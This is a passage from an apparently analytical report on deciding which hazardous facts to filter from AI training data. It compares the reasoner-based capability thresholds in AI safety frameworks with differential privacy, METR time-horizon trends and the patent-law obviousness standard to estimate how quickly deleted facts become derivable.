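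Although a melting point can't be patented, patent law's standard is easy to apply to one. A skilled chemist could have found it by routine measurement, so the developer would keep it. That is the wrong decision for a model whose users have no laboratory. A filtering rule can describe a reasoner, as patent law does, but it has to describe a different one.

AI companies describe reasoners of their own when they define how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its present form, version 3.4, on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. For the most dangerous uses of chemistry and biology it has two thresholds:

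- A model passes the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, to do something already known to be possible.
- It passes the higher one if it lets a well-resourced team do something new for which the team would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. The policy suggests that "small" could mean hundreds. The team might have millions of dollars and people with recent doctorates from leading universities, and "otherwise" could mean a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

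OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar level, called High, and OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches this level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. The April 2025 version compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A "novice" is anyone with a basic technical background in the relevant field. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* was still applying the framework's thresholds on 1 September. The highest cybersecurity threshold discussed there depends on what the model can do by itself with the right tools, so the reasoner is the model rather than a human novice or expert.

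The two kinds of people in Anthropic's policy differ greatly in how many of the five facts they can find out. A science graduate with a laptop, an afternoon and no laboratory can work out the product but none of the other four. A team with a few million dollars and a laboratory can afford to find the factors. At three cents an hour for each processor core, the 2,700 core-years that Boudot and colleagues needed for a 250-digit number would cost about $710,000. The team can also rent enough machines to run rule 30 for a billion steps, and it can make the compound and melt it. It cannot find the lock code unless it has the lock.

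Descriptions like these are still too vague to use as a rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the High threshold doesn't specify whether the model must enable 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Ability varies widely within any group of people, which is why Frank warned that the Livermore result didn't apply to just any three physicists. A usable rule would have to give a proportion and a time limit, such as half of a random sample of graduates finding the fact within ten hours.

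Someone could then test the rule by recruiting graduates. But Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment. In February 2026 it admitted, about a separate threshold for automated AI research, that ruling out that a model had passed it was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). In May the company revised the higher of its two thresholds for chemistry and biology. Naming a reasoner makes it possible to apply a rule, but applying it still takes judgement and a good deal of testing.

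### Measuring what one document adds

These thresholds compare what people can do with a model and what they could do without it. A developer could make the same kind of comparison for documents and delete a document *d* if it greatly lowers the cost of deriving some hazardous fact *f*. The quantity to measure would be

$$\frac{c_p(f \mid K \text{ without } d,\ E)}{c_p(f \mid K \text{ with } d,\ E)}$$

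This ratio is small for a document that gives the product of two three-digit numbers, because looking up the answer saves only a few multiplications. It is very large for a document that gives the factors of the 250-digit number, and infinite for the only document that gives the lock code, unless the reasoner has the lock.

Privacy researchers studied this kind of comparison after a more ambitious goal turned out to be impossible. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't learn without it. This closely resembles semantic security, with the database in place of the encrypted message. In *Differential Privacy* (2006), the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork published a proof, developed with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet this goal.

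In her example, a person's exact height is secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An outsider knows that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals very little to someone who doesn't know the average, but anyone who also has the database can work out her exact height. This is true whether or not her own record is in the database, so deleting it would not help.

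The general proof uses the answers from any useful database as the key to a secret message. Suppose the database answers four yes-or-no questions that outsiders couldn't predict, and the answers are 1011. Someone who knows the data encodes the secret 0110 by comparing it with the answers digit by digit, writing 1 where the two differ and 0 where they match, which gives 1101. If all 16 sets of answers were equally likely, a person who sees only 1101 learns nothing about the secret. A person who can also query the database compares 1101 with 1011 in the same way and gets 0110.

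Real answers aren't equally likely, so the proof includes a step that extracts nearly random digits from any answers that are hard enough to guess. Another step, which uses the same idea as error-correcting codes, lets the trick work even if the database adds some errors to its answers.

This result doesn't apply to encryption because the intended reader has a key, and the encrypted text is supposed to be useless to anyone without it. A database has no such division, since the honest analyst and the snooper see the same answers. Neither does a public language model, since a student and a criminal who ask it about chemistry use the same weights. O'Brien's suggestion of a second model for registered users would restore the division by giving some people access that others lack.

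Dwork and Naor stress that their snooper is arguably contrived, because the outside information is chosen to fit the database, and that the result is no reason to give up on privacy. They conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself" and that any account of disclosure has to consider what outsiders already know. The same argument applies to filtering. If a model has learned the melting points of a thousand compounds, a user who knows that a deleted compound melts 12 degrees above one of them can work out the missing value. A developer can't prevent this without removing the known compound's melting point, which is useful in its own right, and can't foresee every hint a user might have. So no filter for a useful model can guarantee that nobody will use the model to learn a deleted fact.

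### Comparing outcomes with and without a record

Dwork replaced the absolute goal with a relative one. A person who contributes a record can't be sure that nobody will learn their height, but they can be sure that their own record will hardly affect what happens. Let *M* be a procedure that uses chance and produces some output from a database. It gives *ε-differential privacy* if, for any two databases $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in at most one record, and for any set *S* of possible outputs,

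$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_2) \in S]$$

If ε is 0.1, including someone's record can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most about 1.105. For example, if an insurer that consults the database would have a 10 percent chance of rejecting Terry Gross without her record in it, the chance with her record is at most about 11 percent.

One way to do this is to add random noise to each answer, in proportion to how much one record could change it. Suppose the database covers 10,000 women and records every height as between one and two metres. Changing one record then changes the average by at most a tenth of a millimetre. For ε = 0.1, the noise has to be ten times as large, so the published average is typically off by about a millimetre. Someone who knows that Terry Gross is two inches below the average can still work out her height almost exactly. Differential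 privacy doesn't prevent this, because the average would be almost the same without her record.

This guarantee can be stated without naming a reasoner. It restricts the procedure's output, so it holds however much computing power the snooper has and whatever else they know. A developer could in principle train a language model this way, with documents as the records and the finished weights as the output. Suppose only one document gives the lock code, and without it anyone questioning the model would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of naming the code. With ε = 1, including the document raises that chance to at most 2.7 in 10,000, however long or cleverly they question the model.

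For facts that appear in a single document, this would achieve much of the proposed filtering rule's purpose, and nobody would have to decide beforehand which facts can be worked out. A model could still estimate a compound's melting point from thousands of other documents about similar compounds, because removing one document hardly changes the estimate. It would not learn the lock code, nor would it learn the factors of a 250-digit number from a single page, even though an unlimited reasoner could derive those factors.

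The analogy fails when a fact appears in several documents. For a group of *c* records, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{\varepsilon c}$. With ε = 1 and ten copies of the lock code, the factor is about 22,000, and multiplying one in 10,000 by that gives a limit above 100 percent, which guarantees nothing. Dwork regards this weakening as a good thing, because the purpose of a statistical database is to reveal facts about large groups. For filtering it is a serious gap, because a hazardous fact that appears in a hundred textbooks gets no more protection than a population statistic such as the average height of Lithuanian women.

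The method also treats harmless facts the same way as hazardous ones, so a model would lose every useful detail that appears in only one document. Privacy researchers want each record to have little influence, but developers want most documents to have a lot of influence and a few to have none.

If the developer instead measures the effect of documents directly, the rule again has to name a reasoner, because the cost ratio depends on *K* and *E*. In practice, the developer would train models with and without some documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, and the reasoner would be the trained model. They compared whole collections of documents, which also avoids the problem of copies. Testing documents individually would take one training run for each. At the commenter's estimate of $20,000 for a 6-billion-parameter model, testing a million documents would cost $20 billion.

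### How the rules treat the same facts

The table compares the rules, using a cost ratio of one million as an example limit for the last one. Its entries depend on three assumptions: quantum mechanics determines the melting point, nobody has the lock, and each fact appears in one document.

| Delete a fact if | Product | Prime factors | Rule 30 cell | Melting point | Lock code | Reasoner behind the rule |
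|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't follow from general laws and the allowed premises | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Delete | Unlimited computing; *K* is the chosen premises |
| An unlimited reasoner would remain unsure of it | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Delete | Unlimited computing; *K* is the remaining data |
| No polynomial-time method can find it | Keep | Delete, if factoring is hard | Depends on how we measure size | No clear answer | Delete | Anyone whose computing grows polynomially |
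| A graduate with a laptop and an afternoon can't find it | Keep | Delete | Delete | Delete | Delete | The graduate |
| A well-funded team with a laboratory can't find it | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | Delete | The team |
| Its document cuts the cost more than a million-fold for a model without a laboratory | Keep | Delete | Delete | Delete | Delete | The model that the developer tests |

The rules agree only on the product and the lock code. A developer could decide those two without thinking much about reasoners, but the facts in between are the ones a rule would be useful for.

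The table also shows that assuming a more powerful reasoner makes this filtering rule less cautious, the opposite of what happens in cryptography. A cipher designer who assumes a very powerful attacker has to make the cipher stronger, but a developer who assumes a very powerful reasoner will keep more in the training data, since such a reasoner could work out nearly everything anyway. The rules that come closest to naming no reasoner are the least cautious, because they assume unlimited computing. Under those rules, the developer would leave in the factors of the 250-digit number, which a graduate could never find alone but could easily get by asking the model.

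A developer who assumes a reasoner weaker than the real users will make some deletions that achieve nothing, because those users can work the facts out again, and the model will lose material that others would have found useful. A developer who assumes a stronger reasoner will leave in facts that weaker users couldn't have reached on their own. Because a public model has both weaker and stronger users, a developer who mainly wants to avoid helping novices should judge derivability by what a novice can do with the filtered model, and accept that the deletions will do little to stop a well-funded team.

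## How does the boundary move as models become more capable?

A filtering rule that names a science graduate with a laptop covers different facts in 2020 and in 2026, because by 2026 the laptop connects to AI models that write and run programs. How fast the rule's coverage changes depends on how the reasoner's prior knowledge *K*, computing budget *C* and experimental access *E* grow, and different advances raise each of these.

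### What raises each parameter

A model's *K* grows when developers train it on more text and when it learns more from the same text. A careful person could identify the mystery city in the experiment by Treutlein and colleagues from about ten distances, whereas the models had 5,045. Suppose a filter removes 99 percent of 5,000 hints about some deleted fact. The remaining 50 would be too few for a model that needs thousands but enough for one that needs ten, so the same filter becomes weaker as models need fewer hints. Search tools add to *K* when someone asks a question, which is why Wei expected filtering to matter less as models did their own research.

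Longer reasoning raises *C*, and so do larger teams of agents. If a thousand agents divide a search between them, they can find a pseudorandom generator's seed about ten bits longer than one agent could find in the same time, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Extra agents help much less if each step needs the result of the one before. A more capable model can also achieve more in the same time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which people tried to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. They were randomly assigned to work with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The study covered a single task, but it kept the problem the same and changed only the model.

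*E* grows when someone connects a model to instruments, as in the automated laboratories that mix and heat powders.

### What grows and what stays the same

Let $D_p(K, C, E)$ be the set of facts that a reasoner either already has or can derive with confidence *p* within its budget. If *K′* contains everything in *K*, *C′* is at least as large as *C*, and *E′* allows every observation that *E* does, then for deduction

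$$D_p(K, C, E) \subseteq D_p(K', C', E')$$

The better-equipped reasoner can ignore whatever is new and do what the other one would have done, so it loses nothing.

In induction, true evidence can mislead. A chemist might be 90 percent confident that a compound melts between 80 and 160 degrees, and be right, but become less sure after reading that a closely related compound melts at 300 degrees. More evidence helps on average but not every time. Extra material can also hinder a real program's search, as it did for some theorem provers when researchers changed the form of Boolos's definitions.

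The set of facts that a company's latest model will produce can shrink from one version to the next, because the developers may have filtered more of the training data or taught the new model to refuse more questions.

Raising *C* does not reduce a fact's remaining uncertainty, because that is the uncertainty left even with unlimited computing. Models in 2050 will therefore be no better at guessing a random lock code than models in 2026. A model may find the code with a web search, but only if somebody who had seen it wrote it down.

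### The same axioms, a better reasoner

It is usually hard to tell which parameter has changed. A newer model that predicts a melting point better may reason better, or it may have been trained on more measurements. Mathematics gives the cleanest evidence, because it needs no experiments and its axioms stay the same for decades.

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about where the zeta function equals zero. It amounts to a claim about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates the number of primes below *x*, and the hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than √*x*. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion, and the formula gives about 1,700 too many. The hypothesis allows an error of up to about 26,000 for that estimate.

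On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He wrote it in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines long, and its only direct dependency is Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled it within a day. Two tools confirmed that it proves exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, and several independent programs checked every step.

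*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described that statement in March 2025, well before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't make the problem easier by changing the conclusion or adding a premise. A program that tried every possible Lean proof in turn would also have proved the hypothesis eventually. It had therefore long been derivable in principle, and it became derivable in practice in November 2026.

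But the reasoner's *K* had also changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account, whose timeline starts on 6 October with a result announced by OpenAI and ends 41 days later with a more general form of the hypothesis. The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 on a related problem. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov constructed a polynomial with a repeated zero at each one. A polynomial of limited degree can have only a few zeros repeated that many times. Repeated zeros show up in derivatives, which whole numbers don't have, so the argument needed a substitute. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas, one of them new, in a simpler setting, and he chose the setting to carry them over to. He writes that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and suggested the key quantity in the substitute.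 So the reasoner was a mathematician and a model together, and they had a recent idea that nobody had in 2020.

A human proof may also have been close. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft of over 900 pages without AI, though he said it was far from ready and had problems.

The other major success of the autumn was solving the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI settled it in September, and that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. In October OpenAI had released 706 significant results at once. A long list of successes doesn't show how many problems the models tried and failed to solve. The Riemann hypothesis is better evidence because people had named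 it in advance as a test of AI.

Almost nobody expected the proof so soon. Just before the announcement, the forecast on Metaculus was about 2035, and in July it had been the 2040s. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. When asked for the chance of a proof within a 40-day window, Claude answered 0.05 percent. Developers who delete facts because the facts seem too hard to work out have to make the same kind of forecast, usually with less expert help.

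### METR's time horizons

Forecasts can at least start from a measured trend. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task in one hour.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

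People have repeatedly misjudged this trend as well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she had joined METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) she explained that her prediction was much too low because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours, which came from a different set of tasks, was fairly close to her original prediction. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending much of their computing on reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Growth had not slowed by November.

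### A derivation worth 1,000 hours

Suppose a developer deletes a harmless fact that an expert could rebuild from the remaining data in 1,000 hours, about half a year of full-time work. If the trend continues from 27 hours, a model will have an even chance of rebuilding it after

$$3.6 \times \log_2\frac{1000}{27} \approx 19 \text{ months}$$

which is around June 2028. The result is only as good as its assumptions, but some of them matter less than one might think:

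| What we assume | Horizon now | Doubling time | Time to reach 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's figures are right | 27 hours | 3.6 months | 19 months |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times longer | 62 hours | 3.6 months | 14 months |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | 12 hours | 3.6 months | 23 months |
| Growth falls back to METR's older estimate | 27 hours | 7 months | 36 months |
| Growth becomes twice as fast | 27 hours | 1.8 months | 9 months |
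| OpenAI's own research tasks are a better guide | 3 hours | 3.6 months | 30 months |

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, arrived at the factor of 2.3 after accounting for the large differences in how long people take on the same task. A consistent error of that size would move every horizon up or down, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

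The trend could speed up or slow down. It could speed up if models do more of the research that produces better models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for this at one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, and saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

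Growth could also slow once tasks get long enough, and we might not notice for a while. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody knows how much harder it is to go from 27 hours to 1,000, and measuring it would be very expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks takes at least 3,200 hours of specialist work. With 1,000-hour tasks, the same test would take 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work for one person.

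### Do derivations behave like software tasks?

The calculation also assumes that working out a missing fact is like the tasks METR tests, and this is the weaker assumption. A computer can check the answers to most of those tasks, so developers can train a model on millions of such problems, rewarding it when it succeeds, and a user can let the model try again when it fails. If each attempt had an independent even chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 99.9 percent of the time, though in practice a model often fails the same task repeatedly for the same reason. Without a check, the user can't tell which of up to ten different answers is right.

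In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that this may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. METR's update is consistent with that warning. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

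Figures are also lower for ordinary work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a November follow-up, OpenAI measured how often agents succeed. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46 percent of research tasks that take two to four hours (the source of the table's three hours) and failed 75 percent of one type of complex coding task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own real work and none met the standard it sets for employees.

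Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, emphasizes this gap. At 80 percent reliability, an extrapolation from METR's data gave the leading models of September a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes that Naam derives from OpenAI's internal tasks. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If a fifth of the tasks people give an agent are impossible, the agent must complete all the others to reach 80 percent, so a long horizon at that level is hard to achieve.

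For filtering, the messy tasks are probably the better comparison when a deleted fact is empirical, because a model that works out a melting point can't confirm it without a sample. A deleted theorem or missing piece of code is closer to METR's tasks, and the Riemann hypothesis suggests that for these the formula may even predict success too late. Suppose mathematicians had spent a million hours on the hypothesis since 1859, which is surely too low. By the same formula, a model wouldn't have an even chance of solving it until 2031. But much of that time went on approaches that failed. A reasoner with the right idea can skip them, so the time people needed to discover something is a poor measure of what it takes to derive it later.

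### Amodei's limits on intelligence

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei asked what would limit an AI much smarter than any scientist. His list includes the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human institutions and the laws of physics. These limits are reasons to expect the boundary to move slowly in some places, however fast *C* grows.

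*The speed of the outside world* limits anyone who has to wait for an experiment. If a project takes 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for cells to grow, a model that thinks instantly still needs 40 days, so the project goes only 2.5 times as fast. The Riemann proof needed no such experiments and took 41 days. AI research falls between mathematics and biology because it needs experiments, but those experiments are computations. METR has found no bottleneck there so far, while OpenAI expects other steps in the process to keep overall progress from matching the growth in experiments and code.

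*The need for data* may be one reason GPT-6 Astra ranked experiments no better when Tu and colleagues let it work longer. Amodei's example is particle physics, where physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.

*Complexity* limits prediction even with excellent data. In a chaotic system whose errors double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten days, and measuring it a million times more precisely extends it by twenty. Better models will hardly change this, but they can find a coarser question that can be answered, as Israeli and Goldenfeld did with rule 146. People can also mistake a hard problem for an impossible one. Until October 2026, most experts would have counted the Exponential Time Hypothesis among the likely limits on any reasoner, but then AI systems refuted it.

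Amodei thought these limits would eventually loosen, because a capable enough AI could design better instruments and faster experiments. He predicted that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. In this report's terms, raising *C* eventually raises *E* too, but only after someone builds the instruments.

### When everything is obvious

Patent law has had to consider a moving boundary too, because it compares each invention with what a person of ordinary skill could have worked out. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), the law professor Ryan Abbott argued that AI will keep raising this standard. Courts already assume that the skilled person works in the way normal for the field. In his view, once researchers routinely use machines that can invent, the skilled person should be someone with such a machine, or the machine itself. Machines can take in far more of the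 earlier literature than any person, and they keep improving, so he argued that every invention would eventually be obvious to them and patents as we know them would end.

Abbott also suggested asking whether a standard machine could reproduce the invention, which would turn obviousness into a direct test of derivability. Leaked knowledge and hints in the question would be problems for such a test, as they are for the vintage models.

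Abbott's conclusion goes too far for inventions that depend on experiment. For an invention to be obvious, the law requires a reasonable expectation of success, and a machine that lists ten thousand promising compounds may be unable to identify the one that works. If only an experiment can show which one does, that compound isn't obvious to a machine without a laboratory, however well it reasons. Surprising results also count in an inventor's favour, and better reasoning can't remove surprises that come from missing data. The standard of "ordinary" skill further limits the effect of more capable machines, since it depends on the tools most people in a field use rather than the best available. Abbott's argument is much stronger for inventions that need only reasoning, such as a new algorithm.

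Patent offices have not adopted Abbott's standard. In April 2024 the US Patent and Trademark Office asked the public whether the skilled person has to be human, and how AI tools affect the level of ordinary skill. Its November 2025 guidance covers inventorship instead. The US and European offices both accept only human inventors, and the US guidance compares AI to laboratory equipment. But that comparison arguably supports the first half of Abbott's case, because a skilled person has the usual equipment of the field.

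A filtering rule tied to the latest model would follow the same pattern as Abbott's patents. Each year the model could work out more, so the developer would delete less, until only facts like the lock code remained on the list.

### Putting a date on a filtering decision

What counts as obvious changes over time, so patent law fixes a date and requires that an invention was not obvious before the inventor applied. When developers judge that a fact "cannot be worked out", they could likewise record the date and the reasoner they have in mind, for example a science graduate in December 2026 who has the best public model and a search engine but no laboratory. They could also record the confidence they require and their estimate of how long the derivation would take an expert.

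That estimate gives a rough date for revisiting the decision. On METR's figures, a tenfold harder derivation stays out of reach for only about a year longer, so one that takes an expert 10,000 hours would be out of reach until mid-2029. A fact would stay out of reach for five years only if deriving it took about 2.8 million hours, or 1,400 person-years. Deleting a derivable fact therefore mostly delays its recovery, while deleting one that depends on an observation can last much longer, provided that no copy or hint survives and the user can't repeat the observation.

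Forecasters were wrong about the Riemann hypothesis by years or decades, so a review date alone isn't enough. Developers could also test each new model on harmless facts of similar difficulty, such as a set of deleted melting points, and review their decisions early if the model starts to recover them.

A company that runs its model on its own servers can act on such a review by changing the filter for the next version, withdrawing a search tool or limiting who may use the model. It can't do this for a model whose weights it has published, because those weights stay as they were at release, including whatever gaps the filter left. Meanwhile, users can give the model better search tools, let it reason for longer as computing gets cheaper, connect it to a laboratory, or paste in what a newer model has worked out. A developer who plans to release weights in 2026 and expects people to use them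 until 2030 should therefore judge each deletion against the tools users are likely to have in 2030.
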